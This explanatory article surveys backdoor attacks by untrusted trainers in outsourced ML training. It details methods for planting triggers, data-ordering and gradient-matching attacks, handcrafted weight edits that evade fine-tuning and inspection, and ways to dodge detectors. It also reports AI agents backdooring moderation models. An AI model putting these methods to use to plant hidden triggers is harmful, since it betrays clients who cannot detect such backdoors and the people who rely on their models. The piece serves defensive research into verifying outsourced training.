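# Outsourced training as a backdoor threat: what an untrusted trainer can do and what a client can check

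## What it means to outsource training

In outsourced training, a client pays a trainer to produce a machine-learning model. The client decides what the model should do and usually supplies the data. The trainer runs the job on its own or rented computers and sends back the model, a file of millions or billions of numbers. Many organisations outsource training because it requires specialised chips and people who know how to run them. But the client does not see how the trainer made the model, so a dishonest trainer can hide a behaviour in it that ordinary tests do not reveal and that somebody who knows the secret can switch on later. Computer scientists call this a backdoor.

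### Models, training and held-out data

A model here is a mathematical function. It takes an input $x$, a list of numbers that may encode an image, a text or a loan application, and computes an output. The architecture (the number of layers of arithmetic, their width and how they are connected) fixes the general form of the function. The weights, adjustable numbers written together as $\Theta$, determine the rest, and the whole model is written $F_\Theta(x)$. Two models with the same architecture but different weights can behave entirely differently.

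Training is the search for good weights. Take a bank that wants a loan classifier, a model that reads an application and answers "approve" or "refuse". The bank has a pile of old applications, each with the answer that a good loan officer would give. The trainer starts from some initial weights, often random ones, and goes through the examples in small batches. For each batch the computer runs the current model and measures, with a formula called the loss, how far its answers lie from the right ones. It then works out for every weight which way a small change would lower the loss (the gradient) and moves the weights a little in that direction. One such round is a training step:

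$$\Theta_{t+1} = \mathrm{Update}(\Theta_t, g_t, \eta)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, and $\eta$ stands for settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The update rule is called the optimiser. Many optimisers keep running averages of past gradients, so the state of a run consists of the weights and these averages. A saved copy of both is a checkpoint, and anyone who has one, along with the data and settings, can resume the run from that step.

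In principle, the goal of training is to find the weights with the lowest total loss on the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) note in *BadNets*, an early paper on backdoors in outsourced models, that finding this optimum is intractable in general, so trainers rely on computationally intensive methods that only approximate it. Many different settings of the weights do about equally well, so nobody, including the client, can look at a returned file and recognise it as the correct one.

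A client can test the trained model. A model may score well on its training examples by memorising them, so careful clients withhold some labelled examples from the trainer. Accuracy on this held-out data estimates how well the model will do on new inputs, provided the new inputs resemble the held-out ones.

### Backdoors and triggers

Suppose the bank's trainer is dishonest and wants the classifier to approve any application for an amount that ends in 37 cents. The trainer could add a few thousand applications to the training data, all for amounts ending in 37 cents and all labelled "approve" however bad the applicant's finances, and then train as usual. The model learns this extra rule along with the bank's lending policy. The 37-cent ending is the trigger, the secret property of an input that activates the backdoor.

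Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger. If an honestly trained classifier gets 94 percent of applications right, the crooked trainer wants the backdoored one to get about 94 percent as well. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Take 1,000 applications that deserve refusal and change the amounts to end in 37 cents; if the model approves 990 of them, the attack success rate is 99 percent. The bank sees only the first number, because hardly any of its held-out applications ask for an odd number of cents. (The figures are invented, but attackers do aim for this pattern.)

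Gu and colleagues formalize this idea. Let $\mathcal{P}(x)$ equal 1 if the input $x$ carries the trigger and 0 otherwise. Whenever $\mathcal{P}(x)=1$, the backdoored model gives an output of the attacker's choosing that differs from an honestly trained model's output. The attacker may want one particular wrong answer, as with the loans, or any wrong answer. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase that changes the whole style of the reply. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives the example of a tutoring model that pushes a political agenda on specific prompts.

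A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, though the two can look alike from outside. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong. An applicant who had studied the bank's honest classifier might find that declaring a few euros more of income and a slightly different job title turns a refusal into an approval. Gu and colleagues describe such inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". The applicant has to search for a weakness that nobody planted and use whatever turns up, whereas a malicious trainer picks the trigger in advance and can pick one that is easy to apply and draws no attention.

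If a client could prove that the trainer followed instructions exactly, the proof would rule out any backdoor that the trainer added by departing from them. It would not rule out adversarial examples, because honest training produces them too. Conversely, Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were completely eliminated, because neural networks are meant to recognise some property of an input and treat that input specially.

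### The transaction

In the simplest version of the deal, which Gu and colleagues set out in 2017, the client sends the trainer an architecture and training data and gets back weights $\Theta'$. The client then measures accuracy $\mathcal{A}$ on held-out data $D_{valid}$ and accepts the model only if

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

The threshold $a^*$ may come from what the client knows about the task, from a contract, or from a simpler model that the client trained in-house. The trainer never sees $D_{valid}$, so it cannot tune the model to the test. A backdoored model can still pass if it does well on ordinary inputs and the client does not happen to try the trigger. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that users can easily verify some simple properties of a model, but that guarantees about its worst case are hard to confirm. Average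 accuracy is one such simple property, but ruling out a backdoor requires a guarantee about every possible input.

In more recent proposals, the client pays for a specified training procedure as well as a score. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the client publishes a full description of the job before it starts: the initial checkpoint, the dataset, the number of steps, the order of the batches, the optimiser, the randomness and the numerical settings. The trainer runs the job and commits to its results by publishing short cryptographic fingerprints that make later changes detectable. After the trainer has committed, a random draw selects the parts of the run that a committee will repeat and compare. The trainer gets paid if every sampled part passes.

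Commercial orders specify much less. Prime Intellect runs training jobs on its own chips for a fee, and its *Getting Started* guide includes a sample configuration file for a small job. The file specifies a model, 100 steps, a learning rate of 0.000003 and a batch size of 64, but no random seed or numerical precision, so presumably the software's defaults apply. These settings are enough to get a useful model, but not enough for a second party to repeat the job and expect the same weights.

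### Why clients pay, and what they can buy in 2026

Clients' reasons for outsourcing training have changed less since 2017 than the models have. That year, Gu and colleagues noted that training could take weeks on many processors, more than individuals or most businesses had. They also noted that the hourly price of a 16-chip cloud machine had risen to its maximum of $144 two days before a major conference's submission deadline. By 2026, few clients would consider training a large language model from scratch. Su and colleagues describe organisations in healthcare, finance and employment that take an existing open model and train it further on their own data, which is called post-training or fine-tuning. Even this requires expensive chips and staff who can configure and run the software. Srivastava and colleagues describe a hypothetical education start-up that has a good dataset but lacks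 the chips and staff, so it pays a trainer to fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Managed cloud training leaves the most decisions with the client. With AWS's *SageMaker AI Training Jobs*, the client chooses the type and number of machines, the software container, the location of the data and the settings. The service runs the machines only for the duration of the job, then copies the final model files to the client's storage. AWS decides little about the job, but all of the computation happens on its machines.

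Fine-tuning services take over more of the work. With Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, the client writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer and calls the service to compute the gradients for each batch, update the weights and save the state. The company spreads the work over its own chips and promises "the exact computation you specified". Tinker supports open models with one billion to more than a trillion parameters. It uses a method called LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Clients of both Tinker and Together AI can download the trained weights, and Together AI also offers checkpoints from intermediate steps.

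Some services never give clients the weights, and this case needs separate treatment. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) contrasts Together AI, which does provide them, with OpenAI, whose customers can use their fine-tuned models only through its interface. OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations new to the service in May 2026, and its remaining customers will lose the ability to create them on 6 January 2027.

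Decentralised networks are the newest and least settled arrangement. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports the training of a 72-billion-parameter language model over ordinary internet connections, by participants who could join or leave without permission. *Agora* (2026) describes a run in which 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model for 40 days, and the loss stayed close to that of a centralised run. Both were collective projects rather than services hired by a client, but their organisers faced a client's problem with every participant, since any of them might have cheated.

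An open market where clients hire strangers' machines for training is still mostly an idea. Gensyn's *Verde* described such a market, with suppliers ranging from data centres to MacBooks and a protocol to verify their work. Research papers from the same period list Gensyn among working training services. But by late 2026 Gensyn had archived its training products, and its documentation listed no official training groups as running.

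### Lazy trainers and malicious trainers

Calling a trainer untrusted means only that the client has no proof of what the trainer ran. It doesn't imply that any of these companies cheats. A trainer could have two quite different motives for cheating.

A lazy trainer wants to save money. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a client who pays for three passes over 100,000 examples and gets one pass over 50,000, which is a sixth of the work. The resulting model may pass a rough check but do worse on unusual cases. The trainer might also start from a cheaper base model than the contract names, or do the arithmetic at a lower precision than agreed.

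A malicious trainer may do all the work in the contract, plus a little extra to make the model behave as the trainer wants. Jin and colleagues describe a rogue employee who adds backdoor examples to the training set and deletes them after training so that the stored dataset looks clean.

A check that deters a lazy trainer can miss a malicious one. Suppose a client divides a run into 1,000 stretches and repeats ten of them, chosen at random. A trainer who faked half the run has about one chance in a thousand of going undetected, but one who tampered with a single stretch has a 99% chance. A deposit is also harder to set for a malicious trainer. Su and colleagues have the trainer put down a deposit, which it loses if it fails an audit, and they want the deposit to cover whatever the trainer could gain by cheating. A lazy trainer cannot gain more than the cost of the job. But a backdoor that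 makes a bank's model approve any loan could be worth far more than the bank paid for the training, and the bank has no good way to estimate how much.

### When a client can check

Before the job starts, the client can set examples aside for testing, write the specification precisely enough that a second party could repeat the run, and agree with the trainer on what evidence to keep. Most of the later checks depend on these measures, although the measures detect nothing by themselves.

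The client or an auditor can check the training while it runs. *PoTS* (2025) proposes that an auditor verify each training step as the trainer completes it, to catch an attack early. The auditor first does its own training runs to learn how much honest results vary, then treats any larger difference as suspicious. Repeating every step would double the computation, so the method uses a less demanding heuristic that focuses on the model's last layers, where, according to the paper, backdoors are easiest to see. It is unclear whether this works against an attacker who knows which layers the auditor checks.

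After delivery, the client can test the model on held-out data, inspect the weights, or have someone repeat part of the run. Srivastava and colleagues describe a client who notices odd behaviour and then calls in an auditor. That may work against a lazy trainer, whose model will probably perform poorly sooner or later. But a well-made backdoor causes no odd behaviour until somebody uses it, so the client has to decide whether to audit, and whether to keep checkpoints, before anything seems wrong. Prime Intellect's service doesn't save checkpoints by default, and the sample file turns saving on only for the final step. A client who ordered that job and later wanted to examine the middle of the run would have to repeat it from the beginning.

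## How the untrusted trainer became the first scenario of trojan research

Long before 2017, security researchers had shown that an attacker could corrupt a machine-learning model through its training data. Much of this work concerned spam filters and intrusion detectors. These models were cheap to train, so there was little reason to outsource the job, and the attacker could at most slip some bad examples into the data. In August 2017 Gu and colleagues argued that deep learning had made training so expensive that people paid others to do it, and that a hired trainer could change far more than a few examples. By the end of the year three other groups had described similar attacks, some under the name "trojan", which in this literature means much the same as "backdoor". The four groups assumed quite different attackers, and most later research adopted the weakest of these.

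### The rules of the BadNets attack

Gu and colleagues give the trainer almost complete freedom. The trainer may add examples with false labels, change the learning rate or batch size, or write the weights by hand. But the model must reach the target accuracy $a^*$ on the client's private held-out data, and its weights must fit the architecture the client specified. Formally, the backdoor must also work on every triggered input, a requirement the experiments did not fully meet.

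The fixed architecture rules out the easiest attack. An attacker who could change the architecture could leave the original network intact, add a parallel network that only detects the trigger, and add a final layer that overrides the normal output when the trigger is present. But a client who opened the returned file would notice the extra layers, so the attacker has to fit both functions into the same weights that perform the ordinary task.

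Nobody knew in advance whether a standard network had the capacity for both its normal task and a backdoor. Gu and colleagues found suitable weights by training on a mixture of clean and triggered examples. If a trigger reliably predicts a label in the training data, a network that detects the trigger has a lower loss, so the optimiser moves the weights towards detecting it. The resulting file has exactly the layers that the client ordered, but its weights differ from those of an honestly trained network.

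### Digits and traffic signs

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. An honestly trained network got 99.5% of them right. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which the researchers had checked was always dark in ordinary images. They copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, labelled them as they wanted and trained the network on the originals and copies together. In some runs they also had to adjust the step size and batch size to get the training error to converge, which a hired trainer can do but someone who only supplies data cannot.

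The researchers used the single-pixel trigger to try all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. On clean images, the backdoored networks' error was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and in some cases slightly below it. The least successful attack, which turned ones into fives, failed to produce the attacker's label on 0.09% of triggered images.

In a more demanding variant, the network had to add one to the digit when the trigger was present, so it still had to recognise the digit first. Its error on triggered images was 0.56%. On clean images its error was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the honestly trained network, so no accuracy threshold would have rejected the backdoored network and accepted the honestly trained one.

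The researchers found filters (small pattern detectors) in the first layer of these networks that appeared to serve only to detect the trigger. They also varied the share of triggered images in the training data. Ten percent was enough for the attack to work. Larger shares made the backdoor more reliable but raised the error on clean images, which gives even a trainer who can poison any amount of data a reason to limit it.

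The next target was a network that finds and classifies traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. The dataset had 8,612 images of US signs, grouped into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, which the researchers pasted digitally onto the signs. The three backdoored networks classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs.

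Average accuracy on clean signs was 90.0% for the honest network and 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2% for the networks backdoored with the square, the bomb and the flower. Gu and colleagues put the loss at less than 1%, which is right for the square and the flower. The bomb network was almost three points less accurate than the honest one, and its accuracy on speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3%. A client who checked each type of sign separately might have become suspicious of that network, but would have found it hard to say what was wrong without an honest one for comparison.

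The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled the stop sign a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. A trigger pasted in by software can therefore carry over to a physical sticker, though one photograph is too few to tell how often it will.

In another attack, meant only to cause mistakes, the trainer taught the network to give a random wrong label to any sign with the yellow square. The backdoored network classified 1.3% of triggered signs correctly. The honestly trained network classified 82.0% of them correctly, so the square itself did not hide much of the sign. The backdoor lowered accuracy on clean signs by 3.6 points.

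### A backdoor that outlasted retraining

Some clients download a trained model and adapt it to their own task, which is called transfer learning. To imitate such a client, Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs, kept the layers that extract visual features and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The Swedish data had five groups of signs instead of three, so the attacker's original labels no longer applied. The attack counted as a success if the new network did well on clean signs and badly on signs with the trigger.

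They also tried a stronger version. In the last feature-extracting layer of the US network, they had found three groups of neurons that responded only to the trigger. Before handing the network over, they multiplied the weights leading into these neurons by a factor $k$.

| Network after retraining on Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% |
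| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, strengthened with $k=20$ | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, strengthened with $k=100$ | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The paper's abstract reports an average accuracy drop of 25% when the trigger is present. This figure fits best as a comparison of two different networks on triggered signs: the honest one at 70.2% and the strengthened one with $k=20$ at 45.1%. The plain backdoored network loses only 13.3 points between clean and triggered signs, so the 25% figure does not describe that network. The strengthening also lowers clean accuracy by more than the 3% that Gu and colleagues describe. In their results, the strengthened network scores 4.4 points below the honest one and 6.6 points below the plain backdoored one on clean signs.

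Even so, the plain backdoor survived, and the client's new network did slightly better than the honest one on clean signs. The client had retrained only the last layers, and the neurons that responded to the trigger were in the layers it left unchanged.

The paper also looked at how a backdoored model might reach such a client. The Caffe Model Zoo was then a popular place to download models, and its pages could list a hash, or cryptographic fingerprint, of each file. For one popular model, the listed hash did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments mentioned the mismatch. By the 2019 journal version, 20 of the 27 model pages that the researchers checked listed no hash. Correct hashes would have protected users against somebody who swapped the file in transit, but not against a dishonest trainer, who can publish the correct hash of a backdoored model.

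Gu and colleagues called for efficient ways to guarantee the integrity of outsourced training. In 2019 they noted that the first defences, including their own Fine-Pruning, required the client to retrain the model and had no provable guarantees.

### Three other attackers

Two months after BadNets, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) described nearly the same scenario in *Neural Trojans*, drawing on chip design. Chip designers buy finished circuit blocks from outside vendors and worry about hardware trojans, which are hidden changes that make a circuit misbehave under rare conditions. In the paper's scenario, a company similarly buys a trained network, such as a face recogniser for an access control system, from a vendor who has trained it to let a spy in.

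They saw two reasons why a network buyer is worse off than a chip buyer. A chip buyer can compare a suspicious chip with a "golden" chip known to be good, but somebody who buys a network because they cannot make one has nothing to compare it with. Even untampered networks make occasional mistakes, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of tampering.

Their trigger was a class of unusual inputs, whereas BadNets used a mark added to ordinary inputs. They trained ten small networks on 60,000 handwritten digits plus 864 images of the digit 4 in computer fonts, teaching each network to give the printed fours a different label. For one of the ten, the planted label was "4", the correct answer. On average, 99.2% of the printed fours produced the planted label. Clean accuracy averaged 97.77%, against 97.97% for an honestly trained network.

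Here too, the buyer's test data contain no triggers. The vendor could also have hidden the trojan in the circuitry, but the researchers considered only the weights because methods for finding hardware trojans already existed. *A Survey on Neural Trojans* later presented the work as an attack on outsourced training, which is fair because the vendor controls the whole training run, just as a hired trainer does.

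*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks*, by Liu, Ma and colleagues, assumes an attacker who had no part in the original training. The paper appeared as a technical report at Purdue University in 2017 and at NDSS, a security conference, in February 2018. It mentions work from 2013 and 2014 in which an attacker intercepts the training phase and makes a network output malicious computer commands. The attacker in the Purdue paper acts after training, by downloading a published model, altering it and publishing the altered copy. The owners of such models rarely release their training data, so this attacker has to work without it.

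The attacker first chooses the shape and position of the trigger, such as a small logo in one corner, and picks a neuron inside the network that pixels in that region can easily influence. A search then adjusts the logo's colours until the neuron responds strongly. In the paper's example, the neuron's value rises from 0.1 to 10.

Next the attacker makes substitute training data. For a face recogniser, the attacker starts from an average face and changes its pixels until the network classifies it as a particular person with high confidence, then repeats this for every person the network can recognise. The images mostly look nothing like these people, but they work for training.

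Finally, the attacker adds a copy of each image with the logo stamped on it, labels all the copies with the target person's name, and retrains only the layers between the chosen neuron and the output.

The attack takes minutes to hours. The researchers applied it to five networks, for recognising faces, speech and ages, judging the attitude of sentences, and driving a car. Test error on ordinary inputs rose by 2.35 points on average, and about 97% of triggered inputs gave the attacker's output. An arbitrary logo hardly worked, so the attacker had to compute the trigger from the network. The BadNets trainer had the real training data and succeeded with every sticker pattern tested. A hired trainer therefore has the practical advantage of choosing a trigger that will look innocent where the model is used.

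Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, because they considered it less realistic to give the attacker control of both the model and the training data, as BadNets does. Their attacker might be one dishonest member of a data-collection team who knows neither the architecture nor the rest of the training data. This person can add only a handful of examples, which should not look odd to a colleague. The company then trains the model itself.

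The experiments used a face recognition network and about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In the simplest attack, the researchers took a photo of one person, made five copies with slight random noise and labelled them with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the trained network identified the first person's photo, and new noisy versions of it, as the second person every time. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, against 97.83% without the attack.

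A more useful backdoor would let anybody in who wears a certain pair of glasses. To keep the poisoned photos inconspicuous, the researchers blended the glasses in faintly. Within the area that the glasses cover, each pixel of the poisoned image is

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

where $x$ is the original pixel, $k$ is the corresponding pixel of the glasses and $\alpha$ is 0.2. After training, the attacker presents the same glasses at full strength ($\alpha = 1$). With purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images gave an attack success rate above 90%. With a large black-framed pair the same number gave only 7.25%, so the choice of trigger mattered a good deal.

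The 57 poisoned images are only about one in 10,000 of the dataset's 600,000 images, but they could make up roughly a tenth of the examples labeled with the target's name, because the dataset has fewer than 500 images per person on average.

Chen and colleagues also tested real glasses on five friends. For the attack to work with real glasses, some of the poisoned examples had to be real photographs. With sunglasses, two of the friends passed as the target in every photo after 40 poisoned images, but the other three still failed in some photos after 200.

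| Work | Attacker | Has the victim's training data? | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Hired trainer | Yes | Everything except the architecture |
| *Neural Trojans* | Vendor of a finished network | Yes | The whole training run |
| *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* | Outsider who republishes a model | No | The weights of the published model |
| Chen and colleagues | Data contributor or insider | No | A few added training examples |

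How realistic the strong attacker is depends on the victim. Chen and colleagues argue that getting access to a model and manipulating it is difficult, and they are probably right about companies that train in-house. But a client who outsources training has already given the trainer that access, along with the data.

### The move to poisoned data

Later surveys continued to include outsourced training as an attack scenario. *Backdoor Learning* (2020) ranks three scenarios by how much the attacker controls: the attacker supplies a dataset, runs the platform that trains the client's model, or supplies a finished model. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) adds that someone who intercepts the exchange between client and trainer could do the same harm as a dishonest trainer.

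The ranking in *Backdoor Learning* affects attacks and defences differently, which probably explains much of what happened next. An attack that needs only poisoned data also works for a hired trainer, who can poison data too. Defences carry over in the opposite direction. One that works on a finished model may also help somebody who trains in-house, but one that relies on controlling the training is no use to a client who has given up that control. Assuming a weak attacker therefore makes an attack paper's result more impressive and a defence paper's task easier, so researchers on both sides had a reason to prefer that assumption.

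Some recent papers still focus on attackers who poison the training data rather than run the training. *SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned images in a training set, assumes a malicious contributor with no control over the model or the training, and a defender who controls both. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) also gives the defender full control of training and describes the poisoned third-party dataset as a common threat. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) mentions a client who outsources training, but the attack it assumes only adds a controlled share of mislabelled examples containing the trigger.

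This preference is partly reasonable, since many organisations train on data they did not collect, but many also rely on others to do the training. In the survey for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% of practitioners reported fine-tuning third-party models. Of 32 backdoor papers the study considered, 12 dealt with that situation. Downloading a model differs from ordering one, but in both cases somebody else controlled the training.

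Some recent work has returned to the stronger attacker, who controls the training procedure. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) considers both this attacker and one who poisons part of the data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier studies mostly poisoned 5% of the data or less, because an outsider has to avoid alerting whoever builds the model. A malicious builder doesn't have this constraint and can poison all of the data, so the researchers also tested defences at high poisoning rates.

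Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) observe in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* that outsourced training was among the first settings in which researchers identified backdoors, yet "few defenses in the literature address this setting". Many defences search the training data for suspicious examples, but a dishonest trainer can show the client a clean dataset and train on a different one. Others change the training algorithm so that a limited amount of poisoned data can do little harm, but a dishonest trainer can choose not to run that algorithm.

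The remaining methods examine the returned model using a few clean examples. They rely on assumptions about what a backdoor looks like, for instance that the trigger is small. Jia and colleagues tested a well-known method of this kind, Neural Cleanse, and found that the attacker could evade it by lowering the learning rate, which a data contributor cannot control, while training on the backdoored data. They propose instead that the client send parts of the job to several providers and compare the returned models.

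## What the trainer controls and who might misuse it

Suppose a client orders the fine-tuning of an open model, specifies every setting, supplies the data and receives the trained weights. The trainer still decides what its machines run. Someone who only contributes data can corrupt some of the examples, whereas a trainer can depart from the specification at any of the points below. Most departures leave no sign in the returned weights that the client would recognise.

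| What the trainer controls | What it adds to poisoning a share of the data | Could the client see it in the returned weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Data actually used | Any number of triggered examples, deleted afterwards | No |
| Labels | False labels on any example, while the client's own copy stays correct | No, unless clean accuracy falls |
| Order of examples | A backdoor without a single false example or label | No |
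| Starting weights and random seeds | A backdoor that exists before the first training step | A different base model might show; a doctored copy of the right one probably would not |
| Loss | Training that aims directly at concealment | No |
| Learning rate | A backdoor that some inspection tools miss | No |
| Number of steps | Skipped work, or extra steps after the agreed ones | Only if too little training lowers accuracy |
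| Hardware and software | Cheaper arithmetic, or tampering beneath the training program | Only if the saved numbers are rounder than agreed |
| Final weights | A backdoor that needs no training | Not by checking the file's layout, and rarely by comparing it with the starting weights |

A hired trainer can poison as much data as it likes, so attacks that would be impractical for an outsider become realistic. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* considered 32 backdoor papers. In 20 of them, the attacker altered 10% to 30% of the training data, a share the study calls impractical.

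A trainer who controls the loss can directly train a backdoor to be hard to detect. Jia and colleagues describe the Wasserstein backdoor, in which the attacker trains a second network to produce triggers that keep the model's internal responses to triggered images close to its responses to ordinary ones. A tool that searches those responses for a suspicious cluster therefore has little to find. The attack can succeed almost every time without reducing accuracy on ordinary images, and in 2025 Jia and colleagues knew of no defence against it. It requires access to the model during training, so a data contributor cannot carry it out.

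A trainer who is supposed to start from a particular open model can start from a doctored copy instead, and a backdoor in that copy may survive further training. The traffic-sign backdoor of Gu and colleagues survived retraining of the last layers. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove a backdoor from a language model. A trainer can also plant a backdoor by tampering with randomness, so the random seed is suspect too.

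### A backdoor from honest examples

The order of the examples looks like the most harmless item in the table. But each training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so order affects the result. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write the effect of $N$ batches approximately as

$$\Theta_{N+1} \approx \Theta_1 - \eta\sum_{j=1}^{N}\nabla L_j(\Theta_1) + \eta^2\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k<j}\nabla\nabla L_j(\Theta_1)\,\nabla L_k(\Theta_1)$$

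where $L_j$ is the loss on batch $j$, $\nabla L_j$ its gradient, $\nabla\nabla L_j$ the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The first sum is the same in any order. The second depends on which batches $k$ came before batch $j$.

An attacker can crudely damage a model by changing how its training examples are grouped. In one experiment, regrouping the examples in an image dataset by how badly the model did on them cut test accuracy from 90.5% to about 30%. Any client with held-out data would reject that model.

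Planting a backdoor takes a more careful choice. The attacker first makes a poisoned batch $\hat X$, with triggers and false labels, and computes the gradient that it would produce. The model never trains on this batch. Instead the attacker looks in the client's genuine dataset $X$ for a batch $X_i$ with nearly the same gradient:

$$\min_{X_i \subset X}\left\lVert \nabla L(\hat X,\Theta) - \nabla L(X_i,\Theta)\right\rVert$$

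The researchers drew 300 random candidate batches and kept the one closest to the poisoned batch. Training on its genuine, correctly labeled images then moves the weights roughly as the poisoned batch would have. Most models learned the backdoor after three to five such batches.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. An attacker with access to the model made it assign 91% of triggered images to the chosen class, using batches of 32 and a flag-like pattern over the whole image as the trigger, though this rate varied a lot between classes. Without the attack, the rate was about 11%, roughly chance. Accuracy on clean images was 78.5%, compared with 79.6% after normal training. The method is less reliable than ordinary poisoning, which succeeded more than 99% of the time. Its success rate fell to 69% with batches of 128, and average success with a trigger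 made of nine white lines never exceeded 34%.

In the backdoor attack by Shumailov and colleagues, the attacker selects batches freely, so some examples can recur and others may never appear. Their description of the attack as changing only the order of the data therefore slightly understates the change. A client could distinguish the run from an ordinary shuffle if it had a complete record of the run and could trust it.

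A trainer who can use false examples has little reason to plant a backdoor by reordering the training data instead. The attack matters to a client who can confirm that the trainer used the right dataset and labels, because that would not rule out a backdoor unless the client had also fixed the order of the examples.

### Editing the finished weights

A trainer can also train the model honestly, then change it before delivery. Garg (2020), in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, used an optimiser to find very small weight changes that add a backdoor to a trained model. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, added backdoors without any training, and explicitly had the hired trainer of BadNets in mind.

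One backdoor method uses neurons that barely affect the model's accuracy. To find them, the attacker switches off each neuron in turn and measures accuracy on about 100 examples. The attacker then picks the ones that respond most differently to triggered and ordinary inputs, and increases the weights leading into them until the two sets of responses barely overlap. To complete the backdoor, the attacker raises the weights from these neurons to the target label.

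Two refinements make the edit harder to find or remove. The attacker can adjust the neurons' offsets so that their outputs stay near zero on ordinary inputs. Fine-tuning on clean data then produces almost no gradient for the edited weights, so they barely change. In networks with image filters, the attacker also keeps the new filter weights below the largest weight already in the layer, so a client who plots the values sees no outliers. On four image datasets, including digits and faces, the attack success rate was at least 96%, and accuracy fell by less than about three percentage points.

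In 2021, backdooring a network by editing its weights took a specialist. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five general-purpose language models a file of weights and a written instruction. The models could not run the target network, compute gradients or see examples of its task. All five backdoored a small digit classifier, which can take as few as six changed weights. Only GPT-6 Astra also succeeded with an image classifier and with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model used to sort news articles. After Astra's edit, Qwen classified as Sports every test article to which the researchers added the word "flag". Its accuracy on clean articles fell from 94.79% to 94.50%, still higher than the 94.02% of a model that the researchers had backdoored by training on poisoned data.

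That edit changed 119,300 weights, or 0.02% of the total. A client can't pick them out by comparing the returned file with the original open model, because honest fine-tuning had already changed more than 99.99% of the weights. The client would have to compare the file with the honestly fine-tuned weights, which only the trainer has.

Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TrojanMaxxing*, gave Claude agents a harder target: models that read both images and text, including some that moderate images. The agents could run the target model but not train it. They designed triggers that change each pixel by at most four brightness levels, too little to notice. These triggers made the moderation models rate as safe 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. Each attack cost less than $30 in agent fees. The researchers described the task to the agents as harmless weight editing,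 but a safety filter still stopped one run. An agent that inspected the weights identified every backdoored model in the experiments with no false alarms, but it is unclear how well it would do against an attacker who had prepared for the inspection.

### What the client keeps

The client still has the specification, its own copy of the data and any held-out examples, which limit how much clean accuracy a trainer can sacrifice for a backdoor.

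The client also chooses the provider, or sometimes several. Jia and colleagues compare models from several providers, assuming that some providers are honest and that the dishonest ones do not collude and do not all plant the same backdoor. These assumptions are reasonable for competing cloud companies, but less so for two small resellers who may rent machines in the same data centre without the client knowing.

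After delivery, the client decides who can send inputs to the model, and an attacker can't use a backdoor without getting the trigger into one of those inputs. *Towards more Practical Threat Models* reports a 2023 survey of 271 practitioners, in which 48.1% said that third parties could not query their model and 39.5% said that they could. Keeping the model private helps less when its inputs come from the public. For example, a dishonest trainer of a bank's loan classifier could submit the trigger in a loan application, without access to the bank's computers.

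### How realistic the threat is

A large cloud company has nearly all of these powers but little reason to use them against its clients. If a backdoor were discovered, the company could lose far more in contracts than it could gain from one client's model. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of a hired trainer planting a backdoor in a client's model.

Surveys of practitioners do not report a clear case of an outsourced trainer planting a backdoor. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had got around their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Three involved misleading inputs, and the practitioners doubted that two of those were deliberate. The other two involved corrupted training. In one, which was close to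 the outsourcing problem, employees of a partner company who labelled training data and felt threatened by automation stalled or sabotaged the work.

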